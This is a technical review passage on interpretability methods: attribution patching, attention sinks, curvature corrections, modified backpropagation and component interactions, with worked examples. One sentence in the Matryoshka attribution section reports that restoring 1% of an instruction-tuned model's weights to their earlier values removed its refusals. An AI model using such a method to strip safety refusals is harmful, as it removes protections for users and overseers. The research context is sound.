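An open SwiGLU gate also has a large slope with respect to g, about 4 compared with −0.05 when it is closed. Gradient PCA can therefore find its gate weights as well as its signal weights if the gate is open often enough in the data. Trained models depend on this steep region. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) suppressed the response to large positive g in trained SwiGLU models of two sizes, and performance fell at both sizes.

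### Attention heads that switch themselves off

An attention head computes a score for the current position and each earlier one by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the position being scored. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the positions' values. If there are only two positions, the weight on the first is s(g), where g is the difference between their scores. If the second position's value is also zero, the head's output is s(g)·v, which is the gate in the first example. With more positions, the weight on the first is still s(g), but g is the first score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other scores.

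Many heads use a position with a value near zero in this way, usually the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a small transformer on sequences where each token normally depends on the one before it, but the token after any of three trigger tokens repeats the one before the trigger. At a trigger, the head attended to the token it had to copy. Everywhere else, it attended mostly to the first token and contributed almost nothing.

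Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2-7B, where one head is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss did not change when Guo and colleagues set the output of a dormant head to zero on Wikipedia text. A researcher who ablated heads only on Wikipedia would conclude that this head does nothing.

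Gradients through the attention scores are also small in this situation. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that to switch off, a head has to give the sink a much higher score than any other position, so that the sink's weight approaches 1. The slope of an attention weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is then close to zero for every position. The paper tests this by training a single head on a task that requires an output for some inputs and none for others. A permanently inactive head can't solve this task, and in every run the head learned to use a sink.

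To assess how common such heads are, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways of detecting inactive heads in 14 language models. The most reliable way was usually to look for heads whose output was small compared with others in the same layer. On average, they could set more than 12% of heads to zero while keeping accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, so this doesn't mean that 12% of heads are useless. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of heads, because a head can also produce almost no output by spreading its attention over several positions with small values.

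Some newer models have a learned sink or an explicit gate on each head, but opening that gate may not be enough to activate the head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that in DeepSeek-V4 the first token still receives substantial attention despite the learned sink, and suggests that several gates may control a single head.

Whether a patch opens a closed head depends on how far it moves the scores. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), an attention weight of α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.0025, the score must rise by 6, the same distance as from −6 to the midpoint of the logistic gate. The paper finds that patching the whole state at a position seldom works this way, since 90% of the effect remains when all attention weights are held fixed. Interventions along a learned direction can move the scores far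 enough, and some of their effects come largely from changes in attention weights. Saturated attention may therefore be a minor problem for one kind of intervention and a serious one for another, even in the same model.

### AtP*: two fixes for missed components

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP*, a version of attribution patching designed to miss fewer important components. It addresses false negatives caused by saturated attention and by direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel.

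The fix for saturated attention is to recompute the softmax instead of following its slope. For a key at one position, AtP*:

1. computes the position's new score from the original query and the replacement key
2. adds the change in score to g and applies the logistic function, which gives the position's new attention weight
3. rescales the weights of the other positions so that all the weights add up to 1
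4. multiplies the changes in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights, and adds up the products

The calculation covers every query that reads from this key. For a patched query, AtP* recomputes all the scores that involve it.

Suppose a head's attention weights on three positions are 0.9975, 0.0015 and 0.0010, and replacing the first key lowers that position's score by 6. A linear estimate from the slope puts the first weight at about 0.98, a fall of 0.015. Recomputing the softmax gives weights of about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. In the logistic example, recomputing the gate's output gives the exact effect of 3.98, because M is linear in that output. In a real model, the effect of the new attention weights through later layers is still a first-order estimate.

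The second problem arises when a component affects the metric along several routes. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect through a later layer is −0.80, for a total of 0.20. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, so a moderate error along one route removes the component from the ranking.

AtP* deals with this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect gives 1.00 and blocking any other layer still gives 0, so the component's score is 1.00/11, or 0.09. This underestimates the true effect of 0.20, but it makes the component more likely to appear on a shortlist.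 Most components' effects depend on few later layers, so blocking a layer usually leaves their estimates unchanged. The added compute comes mainly from the extra backward passes, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves it.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest exact effects, including the passes used to check candidates by ablation. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer passes than ablating components one at a time, in random subsets or in blocks, and AtP* needed fewer still. In the 12-billion-parameter model, blocking layers considerably improved the ranks of the neurons that ordinary attribution patching had most underrated on a prompt about which country a city is in.

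Blocking layers helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. They recommend both fixes for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax fix for attention heads and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. The important components that AtP* still misses are a small minority, so they matter less to a researcher who needs to find only 90% of the important ones. Kramár and colleagues could not explain why AtP* did noticeably worse at predicting restoration than removal on the John-and-Mary task. They also did not test whether its estimates had the right size, since they used them only for ranking.

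Later work disagrees about how much of the problem lies in the softmax. Edin and colleagues (2026) argue that saturated attention is a major reason why gradient methods fail in language models. Their method, GIM, keeps the original softmax in the forward pass but takes the gradient from a flatter one, with the scores divided by 2. In the logistic example, this raises the estimate from 0.12 to 1.08, still well short of 3.98. *When Attribution Patching Lies* attributes most of the error to how the downstream network responds, not to nonlinearity at the patched component, and concludes that local corrections like those in AtP* can't be complete.

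These claims may conflict less than they seem to, because there are many more softmaxes downstream. AtP* recomputes only the softmax that directly follows the patched query or key, while GIM changes the gradient through all of them. AtP* can therefore still underestimate an early neuron's effect when a head ten layers later is saturated.

### Holding the gates fixed

Another way to handle gates is to treat their values as constants. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) writes each operation of a language model as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. He then freezes A(x) at its value for one input and differentiates only with respect to the remaining x, which gives the "detached" Jacobian.

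Swish, for example, multiplies its input x by a gate s(x), so at x = 2 its output is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. The ordinary derivative there is 1.09, and multiplying it by x gives 2.18 rather than 1.76. If s(x) is frozen at 0.88, the derivative is 0.88, and multiplying it by x gives exactly the output. Golden does the same throughout the model. In attention he freezes the weights and differentiates through the values, in SwiGLU he freezes Swish(g) and differentiates through v, and in normalisation layers he freezes the divisor.

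This gives one matrix for each input token. Golden multiplied each matrix by its token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input) and added the results. The sum matched the model's final output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian gave a far larger error. He tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. The matrices also had simple structure. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Qwen 3 14B continues with "only", the leading singular vectors in the later layers correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "only".

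This precision follows from the algebra, so it is less informative than it looks. In the logistic example, freezing the gate gives M = 0.0025·v, which is exact. But it also makes the slope with respect to g zero, so the predicted effect of patching g is zero, even worse than the ordinary estimate of 0.12. For a SwiGLU neuron, one could instead freeze s(g) and v and differentiate with respect to g. That would reproduce the activation just as precisely but attribute all of it to the gate instead of the signal. Exact reconstruction can't determine which attribution is right, and the detached Jacobian doesn't capture how the input set the gates.

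It also applies to one input only. In the Swish example, the frozen factor of 0.88 gives an output of −1.76 at x = −2, but the real output is −0.24. Golden acknowledges that the matrices change drastically a short distance away, but considers this less important for language models because their inputs are always discrete tokens. That is a fair reply if the goal is to describe the computation on a given prompt, but it doesn't help predict the effect of an ablation, which moves internal activations to values the prompt didn't produce.

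Golden found that the matrices carry content from one text to another. He took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B, applied it to the prompt "Here is a painting of the" and mixed the result into the activations at that layer. The model then continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. This was a pilot experiment with one example for each of three models. It transferred the gate settings from the first phrase but did not explain them.

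Freezing can improve an estimate of a patch's effect when the frozen part changes little. Kramár and colleagues showed this for normalisation, using a toy model that divides a vector by its length. If (0, 1) replaces (1, 0), freezing the divisor gives the correct output, (0, 1), because both vectors have the same length, whereas the ordinary gradient gives (1, 1). If (0.9, 0.1) replaces (1, 0) instead, the ordinary gradient has the smaller error, 0.01 against 0.09 for freezing. They therefore expect freezing the divisor to help when a patch replaces the whole residual stream and usually to hurt when it replaces a single head or neuron, but they did not test this on a real model.

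## Correcting first-order estimates

For the closed logistic gate, the first-order estimate was 0.12 and the real change was 3.98. A better estimate requires information about the metric away from the starting point. Integrated gradients measures the slope at several points on the way to the baseline. Second-order methods use curvature to predict how the slope will change. Other methods alter the rules of the backward pass, or use real interventions to correct or replace the gradient. Some of these methods better estimate the effect of ablating one component, and some find better circuits, but not all do both.

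### Averaging slopes along the path

Moving one component from z to z′ changes the metric by the distance times the average slope between them. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced for a network's inputs, approximates that average from n points on the path:

m(z′) − m(z) ≈ (z′ − z) · (1/n) Σₖ ∇m(zₖ)

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply integrated gradients to internal activations. They set a unit to each intermediate value in turn, let the rest of the network recompute, and take the gradient there.

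For the gate, g moves from −6 to 6, a distance of 12. If we divide this into four equal steps, the midpoints are −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, where the slopes are 0.04, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.04. Multiplying the average slope by 12 gives an estimate of 3.84, close to the actual change of 3.98. A single step gives 12 because its midpoint is g = 0, where the gate is steepest. Three steps give 4.57, and eight give 3.98.

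This version of integrated gradients takes a forward and a backward pass for each component at each point. That is more compute than ablating the component, which takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Moving all components towards their replacement values together takes less compute, because a few passes are then enough to score all of them. EAP-IG, the variant of edge attribution patching that Hanna and colleagues tested, works this way.

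The version that needs less computation, though, divides the joint effect among the units instead of estimating the effect of changing each one alone. If M = ab and both units move from 0 to 1 together, both slopes rise from 0 to 1 along the way, so each unit scores ½. These scores add up to 1, the effect of switching on both units, but ½ is wrong as an estimate of either unit's individual effect, because switching on one alone has no effect.

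### Adding curvature

In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026), Zhang and Wang split the error of attribution patching into the next term of the Taylor series and a remainder. For one component that changes by δ = z′ − z:

m(z + δ) − m(z) − δ·∇m(z) = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H holds the second derivatives of the metric with respect to this component's activation, through the whole of the network after it. Φ holds the terms of third order and above. The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate. It needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, so there is no need to build H itself. A researcher:

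1. computes the gradient ∇m and keeps the record of how the program computed it
2. multiplies the gradient by δ, which gives a single number
3. differentiates that number again, which gives Hδ
4. multiplies Hδ by δ and halves the result

On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching.

At g = −6, the gate's curvature is 0.0098. The second-order correction is ½ × 0.0098 × 12², or 0.71, which raises the estimate to 0.83. This is about seven times the first-order estimate but still only a fifth of the real change, because the curvature at −6 contains little information about the steep middle of the gate's curve.

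Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the path into K equal steps, computes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds the K predictions. If the metric is smooth enough, the largest possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², so doubling the number of steps cuts it to a quarter. The table compares the estimates for the logistic and SwiGLU gates, again with v = 4 and g moving from −6 to 6.

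| Estimate | Logistic gate (real change 3.98) | SwiGLU gate (real change 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 0.12 | −0.59 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | 0.83 | −3.41 |
| Slope and curvature, five steps | 3.96 | 23.7 |
| Slope at one midpoint | 12 | 24 |
| Slopes at four midpoints | 3.84 | 24 |

One step of curvature makes the SwiGLU estimate worse. Swish slopes downwards at −6 and bends further downwards, so the second-order prediction falls even faster, while the real function soon turns and rises. (The midpoint estimates are exact for SwiGLU only because the path is symmetric around zero and the errors on the two sides cancel.)

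### Local and network curvature

Zhang and Wang compared curvatures and found evidence that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of a neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

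For neurons, this evidence is weaker than it looks. If a neuron has input z and output a = f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/da)·f″(z) + (d²M/da²)·f′(z)²

Zhang and Wang's local correction uses f″(z) without the factor dM/da, which measures how strongly the neuron's output affects the metric. That factor differs from neuron to neuron, so f″(z) could correlate poorly with the total even if the activation function caused all of the error.

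Results from Pythia-410M suggest that the activation function causes much of the error in attribution patching for neurons. The median error was 35.2% when neurons were patched before the activation function and 4.3% when they were patched after it, though the network after that function is the same in both cases. Attributing the error to downstream nonlinearities is safer for attention heads, because each head was patched at its output, so any nonlinearity that contributes to the error must come later.

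### The reliability score and Screen–Flag–Fix

To find the estimates that need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|δ·∇m|)

Curvature would barely change the estimate if the score is far below 1, but could double or cancel it if the score is near 1.

For example, one head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small detects repeated names in the John-and-Mary task. Its real effect is 0.765, the seventh largest in the model, but its first-order estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th. The second-order term adds 0.230, so R is 1.32 and the corrected estimate is 0.404. This raises the head to 12th, but the estimate is still only about half the real effect.

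Zhang and Wang turn the score into a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix:

1. Screen all components with attribution patching.
2. Flag those with R above a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Fix the flagged estimates with the second-order correction, in one step or several.

Among 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

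The result depends heavily on the threshold. On GPT-2, correcting only the components above 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with a reported 28% of the computation. On Gemma-2-2B, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 19% of components, and correcting them cut the median error by 30%, whereas correcting every attention head cut it by 90%.

The reported time savings also seem too large. Computing R for a component requires δᵀHδ, and half of δᵀHδ is the one-step correction, so correcting only the flagged components saves no computation. Zhang and Wang estimate that the selective procedure takes 1.9 seconds on GPT-2, compared with 1.6 for uncorrected scores and 5.8 for full correction. The 1.9-second estimate appears to include the time for second derivatives only on the 7% of edges that the procedure flags. R makes more sense as a way to decide which components need a multi-step correction or a real ablation.

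### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama), with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results for attention heads. Each figure is the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | First-order | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
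|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John-and-Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, John-and-Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John-and-Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

Over all heads, most of which have small effects, one step cut the median error by 72 to 90%. The reductions were 56 to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function and only 2 to 7% for neurons patched after it, where the first-order estimates were already good. The corrections also improved rankings. On the year-completion task in GPT-2, the method found 83.2% of the five most important heads with five steps, up from 70.1%.

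In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error on the John-and-Mary task. Zhang and Wang explain that the activations there change too much for a single expansion, as in the SwiGLU gate. More steps undid this increase but then stopped helping. Integrated gradients still had an error of 18.5% with 35 points, although its estimates should approach the exact effects as the number of points grows. Either the metric changes too sharply for 35 points to capture, or the estimates differ from the reference for some reason other than curvature. The same two explanations are possible for the large errors that remain on factual recall.

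The compute requirements are also hard to compare. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so integrated gradients with ten points for each head takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang put this at about 25 GPU-days per task, against 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction. Exact patching is a more relevant comparison for the correction, since it takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about a thirtieth of the compute of integrated gradients.

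The one-step correction can take less computation than exact patching if one Hessian-vector product is used for all the heads, as Zhang and Wang describe in their implementation. However, each head's share of that product also includes its interactions with every other head. For M = ab, with both units moving from 0 to 1, the correction based on a shared product gives each unit ½, the same wrong answer as integrated gradients with all components moving together. These interactions can be much larger than the head's own curvature, which the correction is meant to measure. In a later paper, Zhang and colleagues, including Zheng, found that a typical head's interactions with the other heads in Qwen3-8B were together about 77 times as large as its own curvature. Correcting for each head's own curvature alone requires a separate product for each head.

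### Where the second-order correction fails

Zhang and Wang's error bound assumes that the second derivatives change at a rate of at most L₃ along the path, which limits the remainder Φ to at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. They estimated L₃ from three points on each path, and the remainder stayed within the resulting bound in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The logistic gate satisfies the assumption, but the bound is too loose to be useful there, because even the smallest valid L₃ allows an error of about 24, six times the real effect.

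A ReLU violates the assumption because its slope jumps at the threshold. In the earlier example, M = 2·ReLU(z − 1), changing z from 5 to 0 lowers M by 8, but the first-order estimate is a drop of 10. The second derivative at z = 5 is zero, so R is also zero, and the procedure rates the estimate as perfectly reliable even though it is 25% too large.

The score is also unreliable when the first-order estimate is close to zero. For the closed logistic gate, R is about 6, so the procedure flags it. But R would still be about 6 if the signal v were 0.004 instead of 4, because v cancels out of the ratio. A high score therefore can't distinguish a closed gate that controls a large signal from one that controls a negligible signal.

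Zhang and Wang advise looking at absolute errors in such cases. This works only if the curvature is visible from the starting point. With the sharper gate s(2g), the second-order term is 0.007, but the real change is 4.00. With a closed ReLU gate, both terms are exactly zero. Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite when the first-order estimate is zero, so the procedure flags the gate, but the one-step fix adds nothing. Only a method that reaches the open side of the gate, by taking several steps or by ablation, can find the effect.

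Finally, the score only covers components patched one at a time. In the earlier example, M = ab at a = b = 1, both units score R = 0, but their estimates add up to twice the real effect of removing both. Zhang and Wang's guarantee for the whole procedure likewise limits the error in the sum of the separate effects, not in the effect of removing the components together.

### Changing the backward pass

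Backpropagation computes a gradient by applying a fixed rule to each operation in the network, and some methods replace those rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but multiplies the change in activation by a modified gradient. Like Golden's detached Jacobian, it freezes attention weights, the divisor in normalisation layers and the gate inside Swish. Where the network multiplies two signals, as in SwiGLU, RelP gives each signal half of the ordinary gradient. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

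RelP agreed with exact patching better than attribution patching did across eight models, tested on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Arora, Wu and colleagues used RelP to find neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost fully, and ablating them nearly removed it. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all their comparisons, with one backward pass instead of ten.

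However, RelP misses effects that act through gates. It freezes the attention weights, so a component whose only effect is to change where a later head attends gets a score of zero. For the logistic gate in an attention head, RelP estimates 0 instead of 3.98.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues object to freezing attention for this reason in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). Their method, GIM, flattens the softmax in the backward pass, freezes the normalisation divisor, and halves gradients at multiplications.

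The flatter softmax is meant for redundant positions. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions with the same value and 0 to a third. Removing either of the first two leaves the output unchanged, because the softmax moves the weight to the other. The gradient for each score is also zero. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two, where stopping only one soldier does not save the prisoner. Ablating a single score and taking its gradient therefore both give zero, and GIM is deliberately designed to give a different result, one that approximates the effect of removing several scores together.

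Dividing the attention scores by a constant before the softmax only roughly corrects the gradient's underestimate. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Dividing the scores by 2 raises the output's slope with respect to each of the first two scores from 0.005 to 0.015, but removing both positions would lower the output by 0.99.

Halving also corrects the gradient estimate when an ablation changes both the query and the key, but introduces an error when it changes only one of them. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input X = 3 that feeds both a query, 4X = 12, and a key, 5X = 15. Their product is 180. Setting X to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts X once through the query and once through the key. Halving gives the correct 180. If only the query is set to zero, the ordinary estimate of 180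 is already correct, and halving reduces it to 90.

How well GIM performs therefore depends on the test. Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieved the best results at the time on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which measures how much of a behaviour survives when a method's highest-ranked components are kept and the rest are replaced. Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the effects of patching single heads. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching for the five most important heads in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, but it cut the typical error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%.

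### Learning the errors from a few ablations

Guided-AP, from Zhang and colleagues, estimates the errors of attribution patching by measuring some of them. On a single prompt, it:

1. estimates the effects of all neurons in a layer from one gradient
2. ablates 64 neurons, chosen at random from across the range of estimates
3. adds the median error of those 64 to every estimate it doesn't check
4. ablates the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates and uses their exact effects

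This correction works because the errors on a prompt often have the same sign. Using the median keeps a few extreme neurons from distorting it. For errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.15. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the overall error rose in eight of nine tests.

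They compared the methods on layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each. The figures are for the John-and-Mary task. The reported error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact ablation of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
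| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, 8 points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact ablation of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly by ablation. This seriously weakens the case for multi-step correction, at least for single neurons, which a researcher can ablate in large batches.

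Guided-AP's advantage depends on the task and the goal. It brought the error below 1% on the John-and-Mary task 7.9 times as fast as simply ablating the neurons with the largest estimates. On a grammar task, simple ablation reached the same target in a third of the time. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP adds little when the goal is a shortlist. It also doesn't help with a neuron that has a closed gate and a small estimate. Such a neuron has less than a 0.5% chance of being in the random sample, and even if it were included, its large error would have little effect on the median.

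Zhang and colleagues also used errors measured on 50 prompts to correct each attention head's estimated average effect on new prompts. This cut the error in the averages by 75 to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% on the John-and-Mary task in one model. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may differ from those on the rest.

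### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains the scores directly. All components start with a score of zero. At each training step, the method:

1. picks at random how many components, k, to keep
2. converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k
3. mixes each component's value with its value on a second input, keeping more of the original where the weight is higher
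4. adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the mixed network better preserves the original behaviour

After a single step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average a form of integrated gradients in which all components move together. Further training then tests each component while the others are partly replaced, each according to its own score.

The method leads the MIB ranking with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The intact model would score 1, so these circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, probably because they leave out components that oppose that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the metric allows this. They also report good results on a second measure they add, which counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. When they applied the method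 to weights, restoring 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction training was enough to remove its refusals while keeping its capabilities. This is direct evidence only about the restored weights as a group.

Even with these corrections, a single score per component can't describe joint effects, because it doesn't record which components depend on which others. Matryoshka attribution comes closest because it trains on combinations of components, but it returns only a ranking. Suppose either of two units is enough, as in M = a + b − ab, where a and b are the fractions of each unit kept. Keeping one whole unit gives M = 1, while keeping half of each gives M = 0.75, so training tends to push one unit to the top of the ranking and the other to the bottom. The low rank correctly indicates that the network can do without the second unit, but this is true only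 while the network still has the first.

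## Interactions between components

A list of scores for individual components, whether from gradients or ablations, leaves out the interactions between components. The interaction of two components is the effect of changing both together minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

### The interaction formula

Give each of two components a scale factor. At 1 the component keeps its own value, at 0 it takes its baseline, and in between it takes a mixture of the two. Let M(s₁, s₂) be the metric when the factors are s₁ and s₂ and the rest of the network recomputes. The interaction is then

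I = [M(0, 0) − M(1, 1)] − [M(0, 1) − M(1, 1)] − [M(1, 0) − M(1, 1)]

The first bracket is the effect of ablating both components, and the other two are the effects of ablating each one alone. Measuring I therefore takes four runs. If a higher M means better performance, a negative interaction means that losing both components does more damage than the two single ablations added together, as happens when the components are redundant. A positive interaction means that losing both does less damage than that sum, as happens when losing either one is enough to ruin the result.

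Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write the same quantity as an integral:

I = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²M/∂s₁∂s₂) ds₁ ds₂

The expression inside the integral is the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian for the two scale factors. The interaction is the average of this entry over all mixtures between the intact and the fully ablated network. A second-order method computes the entry only for the intact network, which gives the same result if the entry is constant. First derivatives don't determine the interaction, so the shared gradient directions in Spectral Circuit Analysis are not evidence of an interaction.

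Even a linear network can have interactions if one component feeds another. Suppose a unit with value 1 feeds a second unit, which doubles it and passes the result to the output. Ablating either unit lowers M by 2, and ablating both also lowers it by 2, so the interaction is −2 + 2 + 2 = 2. The interaction arises only because the first unit acts through the second.

### Three small networks

The table compares three functions, with zero as the baseline. In the third, b is a backup unit that computes ReLU(1 − a), so it outputs zero while a is above 1.

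| Function and starting point | First-order estimate for a | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both | Interaction | Off-diagonal Hessian entry at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = ab, at a = b = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| M = min(1, a + b), at a = b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| M = a + ReLU(1 − a), at a = 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |

In the familiar case M = ab, the individual scores for a and b are correct, but their sum does not equal the joint effect. Including their Hessian cross term corrects the sum exactly.

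For M = min(1, a + b) at (1, 1), every measurement on a single unit gives zero, whether by gradient or by ablation. A researcher who ablated each unit in turn and then deleted all those with no effect would lose the whole output. The Hessian is also zero, because the function is flat around (1, 1) and bends only where a + b = 1. The smoother function a + b − ab gives the same results for all three ablations, but the off-diagonal entry of its Hessian is −1 at (1, 1), so a second-order method would detect the redundancy.

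In M = a + b, where b = ReLU(1 − a), component b acts as a backup for a. When a = 1.5, the gradient predicts that setting a to zero will lower M by 1.5, but M falls by only 0.5 because b switches on. The prediction would be exactly right if the researcher also held b at zero. The ablation correctly measures how much the network loses without a, but it understates how much a contributes while it is present.

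Neither measure finds b. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score based on a unit's activation, derivative and single-ablation effect in the intact network can always find such a unit. Adding a unit c that is zero in every situation and feeds M with the same weight as b shows why. In the intact network, b and c both have an activation of 0, a slope of 1 and an ablation effect of 0. They differ only once a is removed, when ablating b has an effect of 1 and ablating c still has an effect of 0.

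### Large gradients on components the network can spare

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, looked for such effects in small four-layer transformers. Each layer had four attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained networks from up to ten random initializations to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. A component's gradient score was the average norm of the loss gradient with respect to some of its weights, divided by the square root of the number of parameters. Its ablation score was the drop in accuracy when its output was replaced with its mean.

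The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting. The correlations for individual sorting networks ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the difference between the tasks.

Ye calls a component a Gradient Bloat if the gradient ranks it at least six places higher than ablation does, and a Hidden Hero if the gradient ranks it at least six places lower. On the sorting task, 21 of the 35 heads classed as Bloats were in the second layer, and 17 of the 31 classed as Heroes were in the last. Ablating a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating all of a network's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points, which Ye describes as 14 times the damage expected from the individual ablations.

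Ye's score is the length of a gradient and includes no distance or sign, so these results are not evidence against attribution patching. As an earlier example showed, two ReLU units with the same gradient length can contribute 25 and 7 to the output. The correlation of 0.27 is evidence that gradient length poorly predicts the effects of single ablations on this task, which matters because people prune networks by gradient length.

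The factor of 14 is also too high. It divides the joint drop by the average single drop, so removing four components that don't interact would still give a factor of 4. The joint drop should instead be compared with the sum of the single drops, but Ye doesn't say how many components were removed together in this test. In another test, Ye ablated the top two components of each class. If the joint drop of 43.8 points also came from removing two Bloat heads, it is about 7 times the sum. But the group was probably larger, because ablating the top two Bloat heads in the other test gave a drop of only 25.4 points on sorting. There are 35 Bloat heads in total, an average of 3.5 per network, and if Ye removed all of them, the ratio would be about 4.

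The effects varied widely between networks. In one, ablating a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and ablating the components together lowered it by 14, less than twice the average single drop. In two others, the single drops averaged −0.5 and 2.7 points, but ablating the components together reduced accuracy to zero.

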